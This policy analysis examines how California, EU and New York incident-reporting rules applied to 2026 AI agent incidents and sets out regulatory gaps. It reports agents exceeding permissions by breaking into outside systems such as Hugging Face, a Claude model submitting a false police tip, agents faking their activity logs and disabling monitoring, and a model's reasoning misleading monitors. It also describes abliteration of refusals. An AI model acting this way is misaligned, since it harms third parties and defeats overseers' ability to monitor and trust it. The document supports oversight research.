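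The Philadelphia case involved a false police tip, not a break-in. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model came across a page about an unsolved murder and used the police form to claim that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but not to submit forms, according to *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

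The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. According to CBS News, Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

### Why California's reporting rule didn't apply

California's Office of Emergency Services concluded that OpenAI had nothing to report about Hugging Face. That is clearly right for three of SB 53's four categories of reportable incident. Nobody stole a model's weights, and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but under the law that is reportable only if it causes death or injury.

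The fourth category, for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, is harder to rule out. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined its conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the agents might have been deceptive, but public accounts didn't yet show whether the agents had tried to hide anything. They also doubted that the exclusion for deception tests applied. The hardest condition to meet was the materially increased risk of catastrophe.

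Mission Local reported that an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research later found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This looks a lot like deception. OpenAI itself called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident". Astra, the model in which OpenAI couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking ability, belongs to the same family as another internal model that attacked OpenAI's systems on 19 July. That is at least some evidence of increased risk. The state gave its view on 10 August, before the METR report appeared, and isn't known to have changed it.

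Even if the rule had applied, the state would have learned little from it. OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report, two weeks after it told the public, and a short description would have satisfied the rule.

The Claude break-ins fit the definition less well. They caused no known injuries, and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions. However, when Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated. It is unclear whether misleading a monitor in this way counts as deception. The false tip is outside all four categories, and Haiku 4.5 is a small model that may not have been trained with enough compute to count as a frontier model.

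A stronger candidate emerged in October, when OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. If an agent did this during ordinary work, the exclusion for tests wouldn't apply, and the only real dispute would be about the risk of catastrophe. No company is known to have reported any of these events to California, but such reports are confidential, so one could exist.

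#### Investigations under older laws

Most of the official pressure in the United States came from prosecutors who didn't need SB 53 to act. In early August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, told OpenAI to preserve all material relating to the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California's Rob Bonta opened his own investigation and sued in November.

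According to his complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators. He is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted every loss of control as one violation by both, the penalty would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

That is less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53, though a court could count violations differently. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. A court order to change its testing would probably matter much more to OpenAI than the penalties.

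### The EU asked its questions in the autumn

In the EU, the Code of Practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July. Anthropic identified its first three cases on 24 July and would have had until 29 July, a day before it told the public.

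OpenAI appears to have filed a report. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), a consultancy's article, argues that the Act may not have required it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) disagrees about this case but warns that similar future incidents may not be reportable.

Whether the Act applies depends largely on which model was involved. The case is stronger for GPT-5.6 because it is a commercial product. But the unreleased research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If it had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the episode was research on a model that wasn't on the EU market. Anthropic could make this argument about its own internal research model, but less easily about Opus 4.7. It would be strange for the duty to report a break-in to depend on whether the model that did it was already on sale.

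How serious an incident is can also be disputed. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about another incident, "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Reuters also linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed. No filing about that case is publicly known, although the victim was in the EU.

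Meta and Google could face different deadlines even if the facts were the same. The Code's five-day limit would apply to Google. Meta hasn't signed the Code, so it would have to meet only the Act's general requirement to report "without undue delay".

The Commission's enforcement powers began 12 days after OpenAI's announcement. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. The office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. On 24 November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) still described the Commission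 as questioning the companies. No finding or fine is publicly known.

The requests came after both companies had investigated the break-ins, published reports and changed their tests. The EU's rules on final reports could still be useful. Anthropic published its July account six days after finding the break-ins, and correcting the explanation took another six weeks. A system that accepts a quick first report and requires a fuller one later suits incidents like this.

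### What New York would have required

If New York's RAISE Act had been in force in July, OpenAI would have faced a shorter reporting deadline. The act defines a critical safety incident in almost the same way as California's law, so most of the doubts about that law would have remained. If the break-in met the definition, OpenAI would have had to report it by 23 July, 72 hours after linking its agents to the break-in.

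New York's deadline could have been earlier, because the reporting period starts once a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. On 5 July OpenAI knew that its agents had taken control of an internal service. If that had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to tell the state by 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and that warning could have helped most. But nobody was hurt on 5 July and no outsider had yet suffered serious damage, so a lawyer would have had good reasons to advise against filing.

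New York's new office could use its rulemaking power to require such reports, but someone would still have to act on them. OpenAI's staff had the facts such a report would contain on 5 July, and they restarted the tests two days later.

| Event | California | EU | New York, if in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Did not apply, in the state's view | Probably applied, but enforcement came late | Uncertain |
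| First three Claude break-ins | Did not apply | Probably applied to some, but enforcement came late | Probably would not have applied |
| January Claude break-in | Did not apply | Unclear | Probably would not have applied |
| Meta and Google break-ins | No known reportable harm | Depends on the model and severity | Probably would not have applied |
| False police tip | Did not apply | Did not apply | Would not have applied |

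No reporting rule is known to have given an authority its first warning in any of these cases. The report that OpenAI appears to have filed in the EU came closest, but the public had probably heard about the break-in first.

### Should companies have to report near misses?

The developers' main defence is that these were tests that did little damage. OpenAI's customers lost no data, and the models were running without the safeguards that protect its products. OpenAI says those safeguards would have recognised the attack as unsafe. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to attack anything. Officials might also miss the important cases if companies had to report every strange thing an agent did in a test, since the first stage of Anthropic's wide search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a closer look.

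But that search found the same four break-ins. If the law required a report whenever an agent got into an outsider's system without permission, Anthropic would have filed four, plus some for the smaller intrusions it disclosed in October. A small office could handle even the 80 losses of control that OpenAI allegedly admitted.

The tests were also less separate from the real world than the defence makes them sound. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in one. A company that tests dangerous abilities with the safeguards off is running the riskiest version of its model, so an escape from a test can be more serious than a product fault.

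Arnold and Llerena argue that a law that requires reports only of mass casualties and enormous losses mostly gives the government information it would already have. They would require companies to report stolen weights and loss of control even when no one is harmed. More generally, they want reports of events that are unexpected, show advanced ability in a dangerous field or expose a security failure. Some experts had predicted that politicians would act only after "a Three Mile Island for AI", according to Fortune (2026). The comparison fits because that nuclear accident killed no one but still led to stricter safety rules.

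The best evidence for their view is how Anthropic found its own break-ins. It started looking two days after OpenAI's announcement and found three cases a day later, some of which had gone unnoticed for months. If OpenAI had told other developers about its problems in May, they might have checked their tests before July. A confidential report to California would not have prompted those checks. A useful system would also pass warnings quickly to other developers and to the victims. None of the three state AI laws requires a company to tell the people whose systems its model has entered.

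Mandatory reporting can discourage companies from searching for incidents if each report brings a lawsuit, because the companies that search hardest find the most. OpenAI already complains that California has singled it out for a problem that every major developer has identified. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, while setting minimum standards for the checks they must run. The minimum standards are essential because without them a company could avoid reporting break-ins by not looking for them.

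## Hazards that remain without a rule

Existing rules address some of the six hazards from AI below superintelligence much better than others. The first table shows what companies' own frameworks and current laws do about each hazard, using the four functions of a rule: disclose, test, report and stop. The state laws it covers are California's and, from January 2027, New York's and Illinois's.

| Hazard | Companies' frameworks | EU AI Act | State laws | Federal export controls |
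|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | Disclose, test, sometimes stop | Test, report, stop | Disclose, report | Possibly stop |
| Cyberattacks | Disclose, test, sometimes stop | Test, report, stop | Disclose, report | Stop (used in June 2026) |
| Agents acting without permission | Disclose, test, sometimes stop | Test, report, stop | Disclose, rarely report | No rule |
| AI research inside the company | Disclose, test, rarely stop | Uncertain | Disclose, mostly to the state | No rule |
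| Stolen or published weights | Protect against theft | Report theft, but can't recall copies | Report theft only if someone is hurt | Uncertain |
| Job loss and concentrated power | No rule | Only if the company finds a systemic risk | No rule | No rule |

The rules in the EU column apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and those in the state column apply mostly to the largest developers. Chip controls are not in the table because they affect who can get computing power, not what anyone does with a model.

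The second table covers proposals. None of them had become law by December 2026.

| Hazard | Sanders–Casar bill | Draft treaty | AI Risk Evaluation Act | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | Test, stop | Stop larger new models | Test | Test, stop |
| Cyberattacks | Test, stop | Stop larger new models | Test | Test, stop |
| Agents acting without permission | Test, stop | Stop larger new models | Test | Test, stop |
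| AI research inside the company | Test, stop | Stop | Uncertain | Test, stop, compulsory wait |
| Stolen or published weights | Stop some releases | Stop larger new models | Test before release | Test before release |
| Job loss and concentrated power | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |

### Biological models below every threshold

Help with weapons looks well regulated in the first table, but only for large general-purpose models. Scientists also train specialised models on proteins, DNA and small molecules, and these are almost entirely outside the rules. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* counted 1,196 AI models used in biology and released since September 2024. Only 2.5% of them, or about 30, had a documented risk assessment before release. The leading companies' language models accounted for 60% of those, which leaves about

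0.4 × 30 = 12

specialised models with a documented assessment.

Safeguards are just as uneven. Epoch AI found them in 95% of the leading language models in its database and in 1.4% of the other models. Many of the others probably don't need any. A model that predicts whether a drug will dissolve, for example, is hard to misuse. Models that predict how easily a virus spreads, or whether it resists drugs, are more worrying.

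For the few biological models with published figures, training took between 10^17 and 10^24 FLOP. A single H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs 10^17 operations in about four minutes. Even the top of the range is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the states'. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) mentions the lower threshold for biological models in the 2023 US executive order, which would have covered only the very largest. Epoch AI thinks that access to good data limits progress in this field more than computing power does. If so, lowering the threshold further wouldn't help much.

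Universities train most of these models, and about one in five is adapted from an existing one. A regulator would therefore have to supervise hundreds of small academic groups, most of them doing harmless work. It might do better to restrict access to the small amount of new laboratory data that could train a model to make a virus more dangerous.

A law could also require companies that make DNA to order to screen every sequence and every customer. Screening can catch a dangerous design before it becomes physical DNA, whichever AI model produced it. But in October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

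The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that general-purpose agents may help people restore abilities that a biological tool's developers deliberately removed.

A ban on superintelligence would not affect a program that only designs proteins. The Sanders–Casar bill might, because it treats help with weapon design as a precursor characteristic, but it isn't clear whether that provision applies to narrow models.

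### Models that anyone can download

Publishing a model's weights also gives up control of its safeguards. The developers of Evo 2, the DNA model, left dangerous viruses out of its training data. Epoch AI points out that when the weights of such a model are public, someone else can undo this safeguard by training it on the missing data. People can also edit a general-purpose model's weights so that it stops refusing requests, a technique called *abliteration*.

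Restrictions on closed models only delay the spread of dangerous abilities. Epoch AI's 2025 comparison found that models small enough for a gaming computer usually matched the best models within a year. If hacking ability follows the same pattern, anyone with such a computer could run a model as capable of hacking as Claude Mythos Preview by about spring 2027, a year after Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release. Specialised abilities may spread more slowly than general ones, but defenders should still plan on having only months to prepare.

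A mandatory test before publication would close much of this gap if an official could refuse permission to publish. The AI Risk Evaluation Act requires the test but gives no official the power to refuse. The Sanders–Casar bill includes both, but only for models large enough to need a charter. The White House's voluntary framework appears to leave out open-weight models.

Refusing permission to publish open-weight models would make it harder for researchers to examine models closely and for poorer countries to run them without depending on a foreign company. A sensible rule would allow most new open-weight models and block publication only when tests show a dangerous ability clearly beyond that of models already available for download.

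A working ban on superintelligence would prevent anyone from publishing the weights of a superintelligent model, but it would do nothing about weaker models. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants her government to have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Like any shutdown, the switch wouldn't affect copies people had already downloaded.

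### AI research inside the company

Internal research is the most important gap for supporters of a ban. Through recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build the next, a company could produce a superintelligence before releasing anything. It would then have broken the ban with only its own staff able to see it. The staff might not have intended this, and might not realise it had happened until they tested the finished model.

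It is hard to tell how close companies are to this. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026. But Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that when they tested agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers the agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results a computer can easily check, where it has improved very fast, and its performance on open-ended ones.

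These findings are compatible. An agent may be excellent at making training code run faster, because timing the code shows whether it has succeeded, and still be poor at choosing a question worth studying. A company's researchers can choose the questions and let thousands of agents do the rest, so progress could become much faster long before any agent can write a good paper alone. The rejected papers are therefore only mildly reassuring.

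Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly as an early warning. This is a good idea, but outsiders usually can't test a model until it is on sale. A company's best internal model may be months ahead of anything the public can use.

Existing laws give officials little help. California receives summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Under Anthropic's threshold for automated research, progress at double the normal rate would multiply effective computing power by 81 in a year. In three months, it would grow by a factor of

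81^(1/4) = 3.

An official who read a summary the day it arrived could already be far behind the company's newest model. At the normal rate, the increase would still be about 1.7 times.

The European Commission could ask more questions if the AI Act applies to a model that nobody outside the company uses. But for a large company, the maximum fine for refusing to answer is the usual 3% of worldwide turnover. A company that thought it was close to superintelligence might be willing to pay that for secrecy.

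In November 2026, several developers promised in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration by governments and companies, to have ways of shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Being able to stop an internal model is useful, but the Call doesn't specify when a company must do so, and someone still has to notice that something is wrong.

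Three proposals would do more. The Sanders–Casar bill would have a federal department monitor the most advanced systems at every stage, including internal use. Amodei's plan would place outside evaluators in the company and make it wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The draft treaty would limit further training of existing models and ban research towards superintelligence. This approach is stricter but much harder to enforce.

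Resident evaluators are probably the most practical first step. They could see how many experiments AI agents were designing, whether the staff still understood the resulting code, and how quickly each model was improving on the last. The law would also need to set a threshold at which the company must alert an authority, for example when an internal model can do a certain share of the company's research unaided. Nobody has agreed on that threshold or on how to measure it.

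A ban on superintelligence would make the last step of this process illegal. It would give inspectors no reason to visit during the earlier steps, when the models involved are legal and there is still time to prevent a breach.

### Small companies and foreign ones

Most duties in the state laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which can leave out a company trying to build a superintelligence. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever and others founded in 2024, had raised billions of dollars to build one by 2025 but had no product on sale.

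New York's original RAISE bill would have closed this gap by counting spending on computing power, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies by their research spending would also close it. Either measure would work better than revenue. A ban would apply to small companies as well as large ones, but officials would find it harder to enforce against companies that never had to report anything.

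Rules are also harder to enforce against foreign developers. The EU can take a model off its market wherever the developer is based, but it can't inspect a laboratory in California or Shanghai. Smaller countries have even less influence. Mottley agreed that a company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, but the bank would probably have to sue abroad or persuade a foreign court to enforce a Barbadian judgment.

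A national ban on superintelligence has the same limit, because a company could move its research to a country that has no ban. The draft treaty handles this better than the others because it starts with the two countries that have most of the leading developers and uses chip inspections to monitor the rest.

### Military use

Armies already use AI in war, but the EU's rules exclude AI used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that algorithms reportedly influence the choice of targets and that armed groups as well as states can get these tools. He also called connecting AI to the systems that control nuclear weapons "a recipe for catastrophe", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

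Guterres wants governments to negotiate a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, such as drones that select and attack people without a human decision. The treaty probably wouldn't cover a model that an intelligence agency uses to break into power stations, since the model isn't a weapon in the usual sense. Governments would need a separate agreement for that, and intelligence agencies are unlikely to let anyone verify their compliance.

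A ban on superintelligence would hardly affect autonomous weapons, because a drone can recognise a truck without being good at anything else. Exempting armed forces would still weaken the ban, because a government could then continue in secret the research it had forbidden companies to do. The draft treaty's limit on training applies to states too, but it would work only if they let inspectors count the chips in military data centres.

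### Job loss and concentrated power

Labour law, like AI law, mostly misses jobs that disappear gradually. Since 1989, larger American employers have had to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, generally those that affect at least 50 people at one site. If 10,000 firms each leave three posts unfilled because AI does the work,

10,000 × 3 = 30,000

jobs disappear without a single notice.

New York State added a question about automation to its layoff notices in 2025, but the form still misses jobs that a company never fills. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would make large companies report both AI-related layoffs and posts they left empty because of AI. These reports would improve the evidence considerably, though a manager may not know, or may not want to admit, why a post stayed empty. The bill would not directly protect anyone's job. Sanders's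 data-centre moratorium would require Congress to prevent job losses before construction could resume, but would leave Congress to work out how.

Guterres says power is moving from governments to "a small number of companies and persons". Competition law is only a partial remedy. Authorities can block a merger, or stop a company that sells models from using its position to exclude rivals. But these cases take years and require proof of harm to competition, so authorities can't bring one against a company just because it has become very influential.

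A ban on superintelligence would prevent the most extreme concentration, in which one company or government controls a system that outperforms everyone else. It would do little about job losses from today's AI. A stricter freeze could increase concentration. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, companies that already had larger models could keep selling them, but no newcomer could lawfully train one. Governments would need to regulate prices or require these companies to share access, and the sponsors of a freeze should plan for this from the start.

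### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and said the declaration was open to others. The Dutch government's version from the next day lists nine governments, including Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

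The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the Call when it was published. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still took part in the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the declaration lacks effective enforcement.

The text supports that objection. Developers promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company could probably keep the promise without changing anything. The Call has no common limit on risk and no penalties. Governments only recognise that their laws should make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, including when the harm crosses a border.

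The Call's best idea is a system of rapid alerts, through which companies and governments would warn one another about serious incidents and earlier signs of danger. An alert from OpenAI in May 2026 might have prompted other developers to check their own tests. But Meta and Google, whose models also broke into other companies' systems, weren't among the first signatories. And the Call commits governments only to exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help.

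At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Guterres asked UN members to develop a broader framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models. He also wants countries to share information about near misses, which would go further than the EU's reporting rules.

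The UN can include countries that other talks leave out. In July it held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and 111 of the countries that came were discussing AI internationally for the first time, according to allAfrica. Many of them buy AI and will suffer from its failures, but have no developer they can regulate.

But they can't make the United States or China join. In September 2025, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. A year later, executives Trump had brought together signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the negotiating.

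Some technical cooperation already exists. The Paris Call's signatories want to make tests comparable through an international network of government testing bodies, which Christoph says includes the United States. If the network's members agreed on how to measure a model's hacking ability, a later treaty could use that measurement. This would be a modest achievement, but more realistic than a complete framework within a year.

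Macron has suggested putting pressure on those who stay out by making acceptance of the Call's principles a condition for selling AI in a country. Google and Meta would find it hard to give up the European market. But the EU can already withdraw a model from its market under the AI Act, whose rules are more precise than the Call's. The condition would add more in countries without an AI law of their own.

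Neither the Call nor Guterres's framework would prohibit superintelligence, but both could help a future ban. Countries would need common tests and a habit of sharing information before they could trust one another to obey a ban.

### Does every gap need an AI law?

Kapoor and colleagues would spend less effort on restricting models and more on preparing society for them. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available. If that is right, people who want to misuse AI will gain some dangerous abilities, whatever the law requires of developers. Hospitals, banks and governments therefore need to be able to withstand attacks and recover from them. Kapoor and colleagues call this *resilience* and consider it the most neglected defence against AI risks.

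They also think that organisations change more slowly than technology, and that this will limit how fast AI transforms society. For example, AI may find a promising drug in a day, but clinical trials still take years. They still want institutions to change, and ask how a regulator could speed up trials without making them less safe. They think many of the AI industry's leaders and its strongest critics wrongly treat the model's capability as nearly all that matters.

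*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) applies the idea of resilience to American critical infrastructure, and argues that operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect against the risks. An electricity company that lets AI balance its grid could keep staff who know how to do it by hand. This would protect customers whether the AI failed because of a hacker, a bug or an agent that ignored its instructions.

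The main advantage of resilience is that it works against foreign, stolen and open-weight models alike, and nobody has to agree on a definition of superintelligence first. But it moves much of the cost from the company that sells a dangerous model to everyone who might be harmed by it. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience. Despite that commitment, a small hospital still has to find the people to replace its old computers.

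Resilience also depends on having time to recover. A bank can restore its records from a backup, and a software company can repair a flaw. A city can't recover in the same way from a severe pandemic, and if a superintelligence escaped human control, there might be no recovery at all. Resilience therefore works well against most cyberattacks and offers partial protection against biological weapons, but it is a poor substitute for rules on internal AI research.

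Liability puts the cost back on the developer. It suits cases like the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim knows whose agents did the damage and can work out what the repairs cost. It works less well when the damage is larger than the company. If a start-up with $50 million in assets causes $1 billion in damage, its victims can recover at most

$50 million / $1 billion = 5%

of their losses, unless the law has made it buy insurance. And nobody may ever discover who used a downloaded model to design a virus.

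Older fields of law may handle other hazards better than AI law would. Biosecurity rules can cover a DNA order regardless of which model designed the sequence, and labour law can help people who lose their jobs, whatever the cause. A legislator who strengthened both might reasonably leave biological design models and layoffs out of an AI bill. But no older field of law gives anyone a reason to monitor internal AI research.

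Supporters of licensing want developers to need approval before training starts. The Sanders–Casar bill takes this approach, and so does Aguirre's programme for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. Guterres made a related point in Bridgetown, saying that AI models must not develop faster than people's ability to keep them safe. Of these approaches, only licensing could prevent a dangerous model from being built, which makes it attractive for hazards from which people can't recover.

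Licensing every model would be a mistake. An office that had to approve all 1,196 models in Epoch AI's database would spend most of its time on harmless ones, and universities would wait months for approval of models used to study enzymes. Licences make more sense for the largest training runs, which have few applicants and the greatest possible harm. These licences would also need conditions on internal use, because a company licensed only for the training run would be free to use the finished model to build its successor.
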